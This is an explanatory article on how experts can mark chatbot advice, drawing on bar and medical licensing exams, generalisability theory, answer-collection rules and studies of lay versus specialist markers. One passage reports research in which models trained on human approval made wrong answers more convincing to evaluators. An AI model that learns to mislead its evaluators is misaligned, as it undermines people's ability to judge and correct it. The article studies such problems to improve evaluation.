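# Auditing chatbot answers with experts: what the marking of professional exams offers

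## What expert-marked exams and chatbot audits set out to measure

People must pass a licensing exam before a government agency allows them to practise an occupation such as law, medicine or architecture. A board exam usually comes later and leads to certification. For example, a doctor who already holds a licence might take one to show a plastic surgery board that they have reached a more advanced standard. Both kinds of exam exist mainly to protect the public from incompetent practitioners, as Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl explain in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (2025). They cite a 2015 estimate that more than 1,100 US occupations require a licence, covering about 30% of American workers.

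A professional exam is used to decide whether to license a candidate. The exam body adds up the candidate's marks and compares the total with a pass mark, the lowest score that counts as good enough. The body may license someone who falls below the standard or turn away someone who meets it, and nobody can tell which candidates close to the pass mark were misjudged.

Multiple-choice questions have been the most common format in these exams since the 1960s because candidates can answer many of them in a few hours, which lets the test cover more of the field, and a machine can mark them without disagreement. But recognising a right answer is easier than producing one. *Constructed-Response Test Questions* (Livingston, 2009), written for the US testing organisation ETS, describes students who cannot explain the flaw in a persuasive message but easily pick it out from four or five options. Multiple-choice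 tests also leave out some skills entirely, such as constructing a mathematical proof. To test these, exams use open-ended questions, which candidates answer in their own words, in writing or speech, and someone then has to judge the answers.

The case for written exams is strong for lawyers, because so much of their job is writing. Olson (2019), who directed the written tests at the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), points out that lawyers have to adapt their writing to clients, courts, opposing counsel and legislators. The bar exam therefore includes essays and performance tests, in which candidates draft a document from a file of facts and law. The NCBE supplies exam materials to US states, but each state appoints its own markers. Olson's advice to markers assumes that they practise law and will sometimes mark a subject they seldom meet at work, which is why the NCBE sends a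 detailed legal analysis with every essay question.

Open-ended answers take longer to write, so a candidate answers fewer of them and the score depends more on which questions happen to be asked. They also take longer to mark, and two markers may disagree. Some researchers have argued that multiple-choice questions are enough, since people who do well in one format tend to do well in the other. Livingston replies that close agreement overall can hide differences between groups. For example, when men and women score equally on multiple-choice questions, women typically score higher on the open-ended ones. The choice of format also depends on the task. Margolis and colleagues accept that multiple choice is enough to test whether an accountant can identify the frauds that weak internal controls make possible.

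People who ask a chatbot about a tax bill or a rash get prose rather than a list of options, so anyone who wants to know whether the advice is good has to judge open-ended answers. In a sector audit, an organisation such as a consumer group, broadcaster, regulator or AI company puts questions from one or more fields to one or more chatbots. People from those fields mark the answers, and someone combines the marks into a headline percentage.

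### One question in two settings

An Individual Savings Account, or ISA, is a British account in which interest and investment gains are tax-free. Savers may pay in up to £20,000 each tax year, in one account or spread over several, according to the UK government's guidance page *Individual Savings Accounts (ISAs)*. In 2025, the consumer group Which? asked six AI tools a question like "How should I invest my £25,000 ISA allowance this year?", which overstates the allowance by £5,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both gave advice without correcting the mistake.

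Suppose also that the answer is to keep £10,000 in a cash ISA for emergencies, put £15,000 into a cheap global fund in a stocks and shares ISA, and remember that investments can fall. This is sensible advice for many savers, except that the £25,000 total would take them over the annual ISA limit.

If a candidate wrote this in a licensing exam for financial advisers, the examiners would have had to decide beforehand whether a false figure in a question is a fair test. Clients do bring mistaken beliefs to their advisers, but a candidate under time pressure may reasonably trust the numbers in an exam paper.

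The examiners also had to decide what a good answer contains. It should give the correct limit. It might also deal with the spare £5,000 and ask when the saver will need the money. Examiners write these decisions into a marking guide, which also sets how many marks each point earns.

The facts in a marking guide can go out of date. In November 2025 the UK government's *Tax-free savings newsletter 19* (2025) announced that the overall ISA limit would stay at £20,000 a year until April 2031, but that from April 2027 savers under 65 could put only £12,000 a year into cash ISAs. In October 2026 a new Chancellor, John Healey, scrapped the £12,000 limit, as Investment Week's *Budget 26* (2026) reported. A guide written in January 2026 might well have included a mark for mentioning the coming cash limit, but by November that answer would have been false.

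Olson recommends that markers treat each paper as an empty bucket and look for reasons to put marks in, because they find it easier to be consistent about credit than about penalties. The emergency cash, the cheap fund and the warning about risk would then all earn something, and the answer might get three marks out of five. But Olson also says that a factual error should probably count when part of the analysis depends on it, and here the whole split depends on the £25,000. A second marker could give zero because a client who followed the advice would break the rules, and both marks would be defensible. Exam bodies have procedures for such disagreements. In the NextGen bar exam, which the NCBE designed for first use in 2026, two people mark every written answer independently, and the system mixes in answers with known marks to check the markers.

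If the same words came from a chatbot in a sector audit, the audit would require the same judgements about the question, the marking guide and the mark, plus several more. Exam candidates sit the same paper under the same conditions, but an auditor has to choose the conditions: which chatbot and version to use, whether to turn on web search, whether to start a fresh session or continue an earlier conversation, and how many times to ask. The auditor must also decide whether to stop at the first reply, although a real saver might well ask a follow-up question that reveals the limit.

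Combining the marks takes judgement. Suppose the experts score accuracy, clarity and usefulness out of five, and give the ISA answer one, four and four. Adding the marks gives nine out of fifteen, or 60%. If the rule is instead that one serious error fails the whole answer, the score is zero.

A marker's habits can also change the overall score a lot. In an audit of 40 questions worth five marks each, if a strict and a lenient marker differ by three marks on the ISA answer alone, their totals differ by 1.5 percentage points. If they differ by three marks in the same direction on eight answers, their totals differ by 12 points, which could easily reverse the order of two products.

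Whoever writes the headline makes the last judgement about what a score means. They can report a score of 70% on money questions as "wrong on money 30% of the time", even though the experts awarded partial marks and never counted wrong answers.

### Reliability and validity

Test designers group these worries under two terms. One is reliability, or consistency, which concerns whether another marker, another set of questions or another day would have given the same result. Livingston (2018) defines it in almost those terms in *Test Reliability*. The result that matters most in a licensing exam is the pass-or-fail decision, so Light, Reshetar and Shoemaker (2024) describe reliable scoring of the bar exam as scoring under which a candidate who passed would still have passed with different questions or markers.

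The standard theory puts this as a short equation:

observed score = true score + error

Lee and Harris explain in *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2025) that the true score is the average someone would get over many repeats of the measurement, and error is the gap between that average and the score on one occasion. Both depend on what counts as a repeat. Lee and Harris say that no definition of a repeat is correct for all purposes, so the investigator has to choose what may vary. In an audit, it could be the marker, the questions, the day, or the reply the chatbot happened to give.

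Lee and Harris describe an investigator who wants to know how well results hold up across different questions and occasions, but who calculates reliability from a single sitting. Because the occasion never varied, the calculation will probably overstate reliability. The same problem arises in an audit that asks each chatbot each question once, as Which? did. Its marks may be careful and consistent, but they don't show how much the answers would have changed if the questions had been asked again.

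Marks can be highly reliable and still be wrong. If every marker believed that the ISA limit was £25,000, they would agree perfectly about the saver's question and all be wrong. Lee and Harris class such shared, systematic bias as a threat to validity, and it seldom shows up in reliability statistics.

Validity concerns whether a mark means what people say it means. Margolis and colleagues describe it as a chain of four claims, which they take from the measurement theorist Michael Kane. For a chatbot that scored 70% on money questions, the first claim is that the marks reflect the quality of the answers the experts read. The second is that the chatbot would score about the same on other money questions of the kind in the test. The third is that it would do about as well for real savers, who word their questions badly and leave out relevant facts. The fourth is that 70% is a sound basis for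 whatever someone then does with the score, such as recommending the product. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the whole argument fails if any one of them does.

Exam bodies have much better evidence for the first two claims than for the last two. The best evidence would show that people who pass go on to practise competently and that people who fail do not. Licensing boards can't get this evidence, because people who fail never get to practise. Certification is often voluntary, so researchers can compare certified and uncertified practitioners. Margolis and colleagues cite Norcini and colleagues (2002), who found that heart-attack patients had 19% lower mortality when a board-certified internist or cardiologist treated them. That is a correlation, and certified doctors may differ from their colleagues in other ways. Most sector audits have no comparable evidence. Auditors are better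 placed than licensing boards in one respect, because a chatbot that scores badly usually stays on the market. Researchers could follow the people who rely on it and see whether they have worse outcomes.

### What is different about a chatbot's answers

Two features of chatbots make this harder than it is with human candidates. The first is that their wrong answers read as well as their right ones. A weak exam paper often shows visible signs of weakness. Olson mentions final sentences that break off, and analysis that starts well but gets thinner as time runs out. The ISA answer has no such signs. Its prose is as tidy and confident without the limit as it would be with it, so a marker who does not already know the figure has no reason to look it up. Bar examiners can use some markers who are working outside their usual field, partly because the NCBE gives them the law. But a chatbot may bring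 in rules and figures that nobody thought to put in the marking guide.

Chatbots' fluency also makes writing quality a less useful criterion for judging their answers, though it is a fair one for people. States that use the Uniform Bar Examination, a shared bar exam, must consider writing quality when grading, which is reasonable because lawyers write for a living. When nearly every chatbot answer is well written, however, marks for clarity are likely to raise all the scores and do little to distinguish between them.

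The second feature is that a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. Chatbots normally pick each next word partly at random from the likely options. Companies also update the models, and the web pages that the chatbots search change. Human candidates have good and bad days too, but each hands in a single script for the examiners to mark, and a chatbot has no equivalent.

Suppose that a chatbot corrects the saver's £25,000 in 70% of its replies. An auditor who asks once will record either a success or a failure, and neither describes the product fairly. Asking three times helps, but the replies will all be right or all be wrong only about 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³). In the other cases, the auditor needs a rule for turning a mixture of right and wrong replies into a mark.

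### The steps of an audit

The work falls into eight steps. Someone deciding whether to believe a published audit can go through them in the same order.

1. Choose the questions, and decide how many answers and markers they need. With a few questions asked once each, luck can decide the score.
2. Find markers who know the field well enough to catch a fluent mistake. Good prose gives them no warning.
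3. Write the marking guide and settle how the marks combine. Without one, each marker decides alone whether the ISA answer deserves three marks or none.
4. Train the markers, and keep checking them as they work. People's standards shift when they get tired, or after a run of very bad answers.
5. Hide which answers came from a machine. A marker who knows may mark differently, in either direction.
6. Measure how far the markers agree, and correct for strict and lenient ones. Otherwise a chatbot's score depends partly on who happened to read its answers.
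7. Decide how much of the marking, if any, a language model will do. It is quick and cheap, but someone has to check its marks against those of human experts.
8. Set a pass mark and state what a pass would mean. A bare percentage leaves readers to guess whether the chatbot is good enough for their purpose.

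## Choosing the questions and deciding how many answers and markers are needed

Exam bodies choose their questions by finding out what practitioners do. In a practice analysis, they ask people who have recently joined a profession, and sometimes their supervisors, how often they perform each task and how important it is. McKinley and Donahue (2023) describe this survey as the evidence that ties the US bar exam to legal work. The NCBE received nearly 15,000 responses to its latest survey. The State Bar of California separately surveyed lawyers in its own state and arrived at the same eight subjects, except that it had administrative law where the NCBE had business associations.

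A committee of 21 law teachers, deans, practising lawyers and bar examiners then decided what the new NextGen exam would test. According to the NCBE, they considered how well each task matched the important ones in the survey, whether it was common to many kinds of practice, and whether a written exam could realistically test it at an affordable price.

The outcome is a topic plan with fixed weights. In NCBE's *NextGen UBE Blueprint* (2025), standalone multiple-choice questions make up 49% of the score, sets of questions about a shared scenario 21%, and performance tests 30%. The multiple-choice questions cover eight subjects in roughly equal numbers. Twenty of the 120 are being tried out and don't count towards the score, though candidates can't tell which. The NCBE drops any of these that prove too hard or too easy to help with pass-or-fail decisions.

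McKinley and Donahue stress that such an exam samples the job rather than covering all of it. A wide professional network helps a lawyer succeed, for instance, but an exam could hardly test that fairly. Because the NCBE publishes its plan, anyone can see what the questions are meant to sample.

### What an audit can claim from its questions

For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent to a job description would be a record of what people ask it, together with a judgement of how much harm a wrong answer would do. AI companies hold such records, but outside auditors usually have to find their questions elsewhere.

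An auditor who samples from popular web searches can say how well a chatbot handles common questions, which is close to what most readers want to know. However, people often type two or three words into a search engine and give a chatbot several sentences about their circumstances, so the auditor has to turn "ISA limit" into something a saver might ask. The wording the auditor chooses could affect the answer. Popular searches also leave out rare questions with serious consequences, such as whether a painkiller is safe to take with a particular heart drug.

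Experts can supply questions about the problems they consider important. A pensions adviser, for example, knows where clients tend to go wrong and which decisions they cannot reverse. The auditor can then make a claim about how the chatbot handles those problems, but can't say how often ordinary users will get a bad answer, because experts may well suggest the difficult cases that stick in their minds.

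An auditor can also set traps, like the false £25,000 allowance in the Which? question, to measure how often a chatbot notices a mistaken assumption. Most savers' questions contain no trap, so failing 60% of the traps doesn't mean a chatbot gives wrong answers to 60% of savers.

Many auditors will want a mixture of ordinary questions and traps, which contain a false assumption. The overall score then depends on how the two kinds are weighted. Suppose that a test has 30 ordinary questions and ten traps, and that a chatbot averages 85% on the ordinary questions and 35% on the traps. Its plain average is 72.5%. If only one real question in twenty contains a false assumption, an average weighted to match real use would be 82.5%. The auditor should fix the weights before seeing any answers, and report the traps separately.

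Keeping only the questions on which chatbots differ makes a test much better at ranking them, but it makes the average score a poor estimate of everyday performance, because it removes the easy questions that every chatbot answers well. Anand (2026) tested this way of choosing questions in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, as part of a study of 350,000 marks that language models gave to chatbots' answers. In a pilot with 15 systems, it raised the variance between the systems' scores from 0.0027 to 0.6958.

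### Dividing up the variation in marks

The auditor next has to decide how many questions to ask and how many markers should score each answer. Researchers can compare the two using generalisability theory, which separates the variation in marks by source, such as the questions or the markers. They can then predict how reliable a different design would be. For example, *Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students*, a study of a Korean medical exam, describes using the theory to examine whether results would still be reliable with more tasks and fewer examiners.

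The formula is simplest for a fully crossed design, in which every marker scores every chatbot's answer to every question. Four variances matter when comparing chatbots:

- σ²(s) is the real difference between the systems, meaning the chatbots.
- σ²(sq) is variation from particular combinations of system and question. One chatbot may be good on pensions and poor on tax, while another is the reverse.
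- σ²(sr) is variation from particular combinations of system and marker (r stands for rater). A marker who likes long answers will favour a chatbot that writes them.
- σ²(sqr,e) is everything left over, including a marker's reaction to one particular answer and plain luck.

With n_q questions and n_r markers, the error in comparing chatbots is:

relative error = σ²(sq)/n_q + σ²(sr)/n_r + σ²(sqr,e)/(n_q·n_r)

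The generalisability coefficient is the share of the variation in average scores that reflects real differences between the chatbots:

coefficient = σ²(s) / (σ²(s) + relative error)

It runs from 0 to 1, and researchers often aim for at least 0.8. Questions that are equally hard for every chatbot, and markers who are equally strict with every chatbot, do not add to the relative error because they do not change the gaps between chatbots. They do add to the error when an auditor compares one chatbot with a fixed pass mark.

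In this invented example, marks are out of 100 and the variances are 25 for σ²(s), 200 for σ²(sq), 5 for σ²(sr) and 100 for σ²(sqr,e). One marker scores each chatbot's answers to 15 questions. The relative error is 200/15 + 5/1 + 100/15 = 25. The coefficient is therefore 25/(25 + 25) = 0.50, which means that half of the variation in the chatbots' average scores is noise.

The auditor can double the amount of marking by adding a second marker, which raises the coefficient to 0.57, or by keeping one marker and asking 30 questions, which raises it to 0.63. The extra questions help more because they reduce the largest source of error (200), which a second marker does not reduce.

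The table shows some other designs. Its last column gives the smallest gap between two chatbots that would be unlikely to arise by chance, which Anand calculates as 1.96 × √(2 × relative error).

| Design (invented figures) | Questions | Marks per chatbot | Coefficient | Smallest clear gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One marker | 15 | 15 | 0.50 | 13.9 |
| Two markers, both scoring everything | 15 | 30 | 0.57 | 12.1 |
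| One marker | 30 | 30 | 0.63 | 10.7 |
| Two markers, half the questions each | 30 | 30 | 0.67 | 9.8 |
| One marker | 240 | 240 | 0.80 | 6.9 |
| Two markers, both scoring everything | 67 | 134 | 0.80 | 6.9 |
| Two markers, half the questions each | 80 | 80 | 0.80 | 6.9 |

Extra questions eventually stop helping much. With one marker, σ²(sr) stays at 5 however many questions the auditor asks, so the coefficient cannot exceed 25/30, or 0.83. Above about 80 marks per chatbot, using two markers to score every answer works better than using one marker to score twice as many questions.

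Splitting the questions between two markers is better than giving them all to either one, provided that the same marker scores every chatbot's answer to a given question. But only one marker then scores each answer, so the auditor can't tell how far the markers agree. A sensible compromise is to split most of the questions and have both markers score the rest.

### Whether questions outweigh markers in real exams

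In the invented figures, questions cause far more error than markers do, but the pattern in real exams is less clear. PLAB 2 is a practical exam for doctors who qualified abroad and want to work in Britain's National Health Service. Candidates complete 18 stations, usually with an actor playing a patient, and one examiner marks them at each station. Homer (2022), in *Pass/fail decisions and standards*, analysed 313,593 station marks from 442 sittings. Differences between candidates accounted for 11.4% of the variance, stations for 5.7%, examiners for 15.9% and the sitting for 0.5%. The remaining 66.5% was unexplained.

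Examiners therefore varied nearly three times as much as stations. But these figures measure only how strict each examiner was and how hard each station was across all candidates. The formula for relative error depends instead on combinations, such as a candidate who is good at one station and poor at another. Each candidate took each station only once, with one examiner, so Homer could not separate these combinations from luck, and the 66.5% includes both.

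Several markers have to score the same performances to separate the terms. In *Clinical assessment of transthoracic echocardiography skills*, every marker independently rated every one of the doctors' ultrasound scans of the heart. A fully crossed study like this can show whether the combinations with markers or those with cases cause more error. If markers matter more, spending an audit's whole budget on extra questions could be the wrong choice.

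Many brief tests can together give a usable result even when each one is unreliable. From Homer's figures, a single PLAB 2 station would have a reliability coefficient of about 0.15, but 18 stations together reach 0.75. Counting differences in station difficulty and examiner strictness as error lowers the 18-station figure to 0.68. Homer (2023) estimated how often differences between examiners changed a result in a follow-up paper, *Towards a more nuanced conceptualisation of differential examiner stringency in OSCEs*. At a single station, about 5% of results were wrongful passes and about 5% were wrongful fails. Over the whole exam, the rates fell to 0.4% and 3.3%, largely because each candidate had met many examiners.

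Anand's study is closer to a sector audit because it compares chatbots, but its markers are language models, and human experts may behave differently. On two of the three published question sets in the study, differences between systems made up less than 5% of the variation in marks. Anand also measured the highest coefficient that a single marker could reach with unlimited questions. With a pool of six current models as possible markers, it ranged from 0.80 to 0.93, depending on the question set. Adding three more markers to the pool, including an outdated model and a deliberately weak one, lowered the range to 0.60 to 0.79.

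Improving the marking instructions can take less work than adding markers. For one question set, Anand replaced a general marking guide with the set's own instructions, which had a wider scale and some reference answers. With 30 questions, the number of model markers needed to reach 0.8 fell from 18 to three.

Since the balance depends on the questions and the markers, an auditor should measure it in a pilot. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small trial that varies whatever will vary in real use, including how people word the question. If three markers each scored four chatbots' answers to ten questions, the pilot would need 120 marks. That is enough to tell roughly whether questions or markers cause more error, but not enough for precise figures.

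The pilot can't estimate σ²(s) with much precision, because a handful of chatbots is too few to show how much chatbots differ in general. Even with 42 systems, Anand's estimate of that variance was uncertain by more than 100%, whereas the estimate of the smallest clear gap was uncertain by about 7%. The smallest clear gap is therefore the better figure to publish. Readers can also use it directly. For example, if two chatbots are four points apart and the test can only detect gaps of ten or more, their ranking means very little.

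### Asking the same question more than once

Repeating a question shows whether a chatbot answers it consistently, which matters to users, but repeats add much less to the average score than new questions do. Suppose that an auditor asks 121 questions five times each and collects 605 answers. If the marks for the same question have a correlation of 0.8 from one run to the next, most of each repeat is old information. The standard adjustment divides the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of runs and ρ is the correlation:

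605 / (1 + 4 × 0.8) = 605 / 4.2 ≈ 144

The 605 answers estimate the average about as precisely as single answers to 144 different questions would. Repeating the same questions an unlimited number of times would raise that equivalent only to about 151. An auditor who treats all 605 answers as independent will report a margin of error about half as wide as it should be.

Repeating questions adds more information when a chatbot's answers are erratic. With a correlation of 0.2 between answers to the same question, the same 605 answers would give as much information as 336 independent ones. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for checking which brands language models recommend, uses generalisability theory to decide whether an audit needs more runs, more models or both. For a sector audit with a limited marking budget, a reasonable plan is to ask most questions once and repeat a random subset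 several times to measure consistency.

Repeats also can't correct a systematic mistake. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models mark student essays several times each. Averaging a model's repeated marks made them steadier but no closer to the marks people gave. Similarly, a chatbot that always accepts the £25,000 allowance will be wrong on every run.

Auditors seldom publish enough for readers to check any of this, if research papers are a guide. Anand examined papers that used models as markers to compare systems, and fewer than one in four stated whether the researchers had run the evaluation more than once.

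### How uncertain an average score is

An auditor can work out a rough margin of error without a full breakdown of the variance. Suppose a chatbot averages 70% over 15 questions, and its scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error, which measures how much the average would typically move with a different set of 15 questions, is 20/√15, or about 5 points. The 95% margin of error is then about 11 points, which gives a range from 59% to 81%. Halving the standard error would take 60 questions.

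This calculation treats the questions as a random sample from a larger group. If they are the 15 most popular searches about ISAs, and the auditor claims nothing about any others, there is no error from sampling questions. If the auditor invented 15 questions to trip up the chatbot, it is hard to say what larger group they represent, and the margin of error will look more meaningful than it is. The calculation also doesn't account for how strict the markers are, so a strict marker could have lowered all 15 scores without widening the margin of error.

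Auditors can estimate the gap between two chatbots more precisely by asking both the same questions. If each chatbot answered a different set of 15, the standard error of the gap would be about 7.3 points, because either one might have drawn the harder set. On a shared set, a hard question tends to lower both scores, so subtracting one score from the other removes much of that effect. The standard error falls to 5.2 points if the correlation between the two chatbots' question scores is 0.5, and to 3.3 points if it is 0.8.

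To get this benefit, the auditor has to calculate the difference between the two chatbots' scores on each question and work out the standard error from those differences. Checking whether two separate margins of error overlap loses this benefit. It also helps to have the same people mark both chatbots' answers, since their strictness then cancels out too.

### Collecting the answers

These calculations assume that each chatbot had the same chance to answer well. To make sure of that, an auditor should settle on written rules before collecting any answers.

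Each question should start in a fresh session, either with memory of past conversations turned off or on a new account. Otherwise an earlier question about ISA limits might help the chatbot answer the next one. Follow-up questions are fine if they are part of the test, but every chatbot should get them in the same words.

The auditor should use the settings that most users have, normally the defaults. If the auditor turns on web search or a slower "thinking" mode, the score applies only to the product with that setting on. Similarly, a score for answers collected through an API, the connection that programmers use, applies only to the API, because the consumer app may add its own instructions and search tools. Free and paid accounts may also use different models.

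The auditor should record the exact version of each model where the company discloses it, along with the date and time, because a newer version can give different results. In five comparisons by Sunkavalli between an older and a newer model from the same company, the marks for the same essays shifted every time, by as much as 133 points out of 1,000. One of the 12 models became unavailable partway through the study. Those models were marking essays, but a company can also replace the model behind a chatbot that gives advice, sometimes without changing the model's name.

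Sunkavalli guarded against this by giving every model the same 12 essays at the start, during and at the end of the work. An auditor can likewise ask a few fixed questions at the beginning and end of collection. Asking all the chatbots each question on the same day also helps, because the right answer can change. For example, the planned £12,000 limit on cash ISAs was a correct answer only until the government dropped it.

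Location matters for the same reason. Income tax bands in Scotland differ from those in England, and a chatbot may use the internet connection to guess where the user is. The auditor should collect answers in the country the audit covers, record the location, and include it in the question if a real user would probably mention it.

Blank and repeated replies need a rule as well. In Anand's study, some models returned nothing and could have dropped out of the results unnoticed. At first, 99.8% of the repeated requests returned an exact copy of an earlier reply, because a service between the researcher and the models was storing and reusing replies. An auditor who missed this would have concluded that the models were almost perfectly consistent. The safest course is to save every reply in full, including refusals, blanks and links to sources, and to decide beforehand when to ask again, because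 retrying only the bad answers would raise the score.

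## Deciding who is able to judge a fluent answer

Once the answers are saved, the auditor needs people to mark them. An exam body can set four conditions for its markers: a licence or an equivalent qualification, recent work in the field, good results on practice answers, and reliable marking once they start. A licence shows that a marker once met the standard, and recent work makes it more likely that they know the current rules. Practice answers show whether they can apply a marking guide, which is a different skill from doing the job. If a marker's marks keep differing from the agreed marks, the exam body can retrain them or stop using them.

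In Colorado, people who mark bar exam essays attend a national training session and then another with their own team, according to the Colorado Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel's *Holistic Grading*. At regular intervals, everyone on a team marks the same essay. If their marks differ, they discuss why and then review the essays they have marked since the last shared one. They do no other work during the several days of marking.

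PACES is a practical exam that doctors in Britain and elsewhere take on the way to becoming hospital specialists. Its examiners are senior doctors who train before they mark and work in pairs to watch candidates. A senior hospital doctor needs a licence to practise, so the job is good evidence of both qualification and recent experience.

An auditor can copy these conditions, but job titles often don't match the questions closely. A "financial expert" could be a regulated adviser, an economist or a journalist, and only the adviser is likely to have arranged a pension transfer. Years of experience are easy to report, and OpenAI required at least four when it recruited professionals for GDPval, its test of AI on workplace tasks. It is more useful to know which problems the markers deal with at work and how well they marked practice answers.

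### Whether non-specialists can spot a bad answer

Two early experiments suggested that careful members of the public with a search engine are poor substitutes for specialists, who are expensive and hard to recruit. In one, *GPQA* (Rein and colleagues, 2023), specialists wrote 448 very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other specialists in the same field got 65% right. Highly educated people from other fields got 34%, even though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on each question on average. Guessing would have given 25%.

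Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied models trained partly on people's approval of their answers. This training did not make the models better at the tasks in the experiment, but it made their wrong answers more convincing. People working to a time limit accepted 24% more of the wrong answers on reading questions and 18% more on programming tasks.

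Those tasks were harder than most questions in a sector audit. Researchers have since tested how ordinary people respond to AI advice on health, law and money.

The most worrying health result comes from Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, published in NEJM AI in 2025. They took 150 questions from a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer them too. Four doctors rated the accuracy of the AI answers. In one experiment, 96 participants each read ten answers without knowing who had written them. Participants called 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, 87% of the inaccurate ones and 81% of the real doctors' answers. However, the "inaccurate" group included answers that most of the doctors had rated "maybe", so some were doubtful rather than false.

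Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 chatbot answers about problems such as chest pain and heartburn, five of them inaccurate. People trusted the inaccurate answers about two points less than the accurate ones on a seven-point scale. Even so, between 11% and 36% of them judged each inaccurate answer to be accurate. For the bad advice on chest pain, and again for the bad advice on headaches with disturbed vision, 58% either accepted it or had no view. The researchers themselves decided which answers were accurate, without a clinician, and the errors may have been more obvious than those in a typical chatbot answer.

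Doctors and lay people also differed in a small study in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026). Five doctors and ten lay people rated three chatbots' answers to 30 health questions from Reddit. The doctors' ratings clearly separated the chatbots, but the lay people gave all three about the same ratings, so an audit that used only lay people would have found little difference between them. The two groups used different rating forms, so this is only indirect evidence that the lay people missed errors.

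Picking the good parts out of a mixed answer is difficult too. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems. Most consulted one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home. Given the full descriptions, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but people using them did so less than 34.5% of the time. This was partly because people left out symptoms and partly because they chose poorly among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. The conditions that people finally listed were correct only slightly more often, at 38.7%.

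*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments on legal advice, with 288 people in total. When people didn't know who had written the advice, they were more willing to act on a language model's than on a lawyer's. One question concerned a neighbour who seemed about to demolish a house without permission. The lawyer cited the general requirement for planning permission, while the model relied on a rule for conservation areas, although the question hadn't mentioned a conservation area. A planning lawyer would probably notice that, but most readers have no reason to. The experiments measured willingness to act and did not test whether people could find legal errors.

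People also follow financial advice readily. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among 11 products. Each then saw either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation. Of the 81% who changed their choice, 95% moved towards the recommendation they had seen, typically about halfway. Neither recommendation was wrong, so this shows how much people defer to advice rather than whether they can recognise a mistake.

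### What sways them

A confident tone seems to have little effect on trust, as Denecke and Gabarron found. In the study by Choi and colleagues, adding a short explanation to the pension advice made no detectable difference. But in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), people trusted an extroverted AI adviser more than a conscientious one, although the extroverted one gave worse advice. In the experiments by Shekar and colleagues, people also rated the AI health answers as easier to understand than the doctors', though both sets had similar lengths and scores on a standard readability measure.

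Together, the studies suggest that untrained readers notice some errors but miss too many to certify that advice is accurate. They probably miss errors more because they lack the relevant knowledge than because confident prose persuades them. Someone who doesn't know the ISA limit will miss a mistake about it even when the answer sounds hesitant.

None of these studies trained people as markers or gave them a marking guide, so non-specialists with that support might do better. Lay people are also the right judges of some things. In the study by Afolabi and colleagues, the ChatGPT answers that doctors rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand, which an audit that used only doctors would have missed. To find out whether advice is usable, an auditor can ask people like the intended users what they would do next, and have a specialist check whether that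 would be safe.

### What could help a non-specialist

Links to sources help only if the marker opens them and can understand what they find. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had people check factual claims using either retrieved passages or a language model's explanation. People who used explanations were faster and about as accurate as those who used passages, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. An auditor should therefore send markers to the source rather than to a chatbot's summary.

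A second model's criticism can also help. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had two models argue for opposite answers to questions about a story that the human judges had not read. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. But they only had to choose between two answers, one of which was correct, and the models could quote from the story. Someone marking an open-ended answer about tax has neither advantage, and both models might overlook the same outdated rule.

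Reference answers and expert checklists have more support from exam practice than from experiments with lay markers. Olson notes that bar exam markers, who are lawyers, may want to read the authorities behind the NCBE's legal analysis as well as the analysis itself when they work outside their usual field. For a lay marker, a checklist can replace "Is this good advice?" with "Does the answer give the £20,000 limit?", which anyone can judge. It can't list every false statement a chatbot might make, so the marker should also send any factual claim that isn't on the list to a specialist.

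An auditor can test this arrangement before relying on it. Suppose specialists find 20 serious errors in a trial batch, and lay markers with a checklist catch 18 of them. That is a 90% detection rate, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%. For drug doses, even 97% might be too low.

The trial can also show whether style affects a marker's judgement. For *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), 285 Americans rated financial advice written in three styles, each with the same facts, figures and reasoning. An auditor could rewrite a few practice answers in the same way. A marker who gives two versions different scores for accuracy is responding to the style.

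### Where specialists fall short

Even specialists can disagree about whether an answer contains a mistake. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, asked three doctors to judge ChatGPT's answers to 70 questions that a German hospital's drug information service had received. The doctors, who had one, four and 23 years of experience, reported factual errors in 46%, 33% and 56% of the answers respectively. If an answer needed to be free of factual errors to pass, the chatbot's pass rate would have been 54%, 67% or 44%, depending on the marker.

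The doctor with 23 years' experience found the most errors and was also the only specialist in clinical pharmacology, the study of how drugs affect patients. The one who found the fewest had four years' experience, so years of practice alone don't explain the pattern. All three nearly always preferred the human doctors' answers to ChatGPT's, which shows that markers can agree on which answer is better and still disagree about what is wrong with it. Part of the disagreement was over what counts as an error, because the doctors sometimes included missing information. The ChatGPT version dates from 2023, so the error rates are a poor guide to current products, but the differences between the markers are still a useful warning.

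A marker can belong to the right profession but work in the wrong sub-field. The five doctors in the Reddit study worked in general practice, dermatology, radiology and anaesthetics. A radiologist has a medical degree but may seldom treat rashes, just as a tax adviser may know little about state benefits. Such a marker can follow the answer but may not realise that a rare exception applies.

Knowledge also goes out of date. An adviser who last read about ISAs in the summer of 2026 might still expect the cash ISA limit that the government has since dropped. A chatbot with web search might have the newer information, and an adviser marking from memory would then fail a correct answer.

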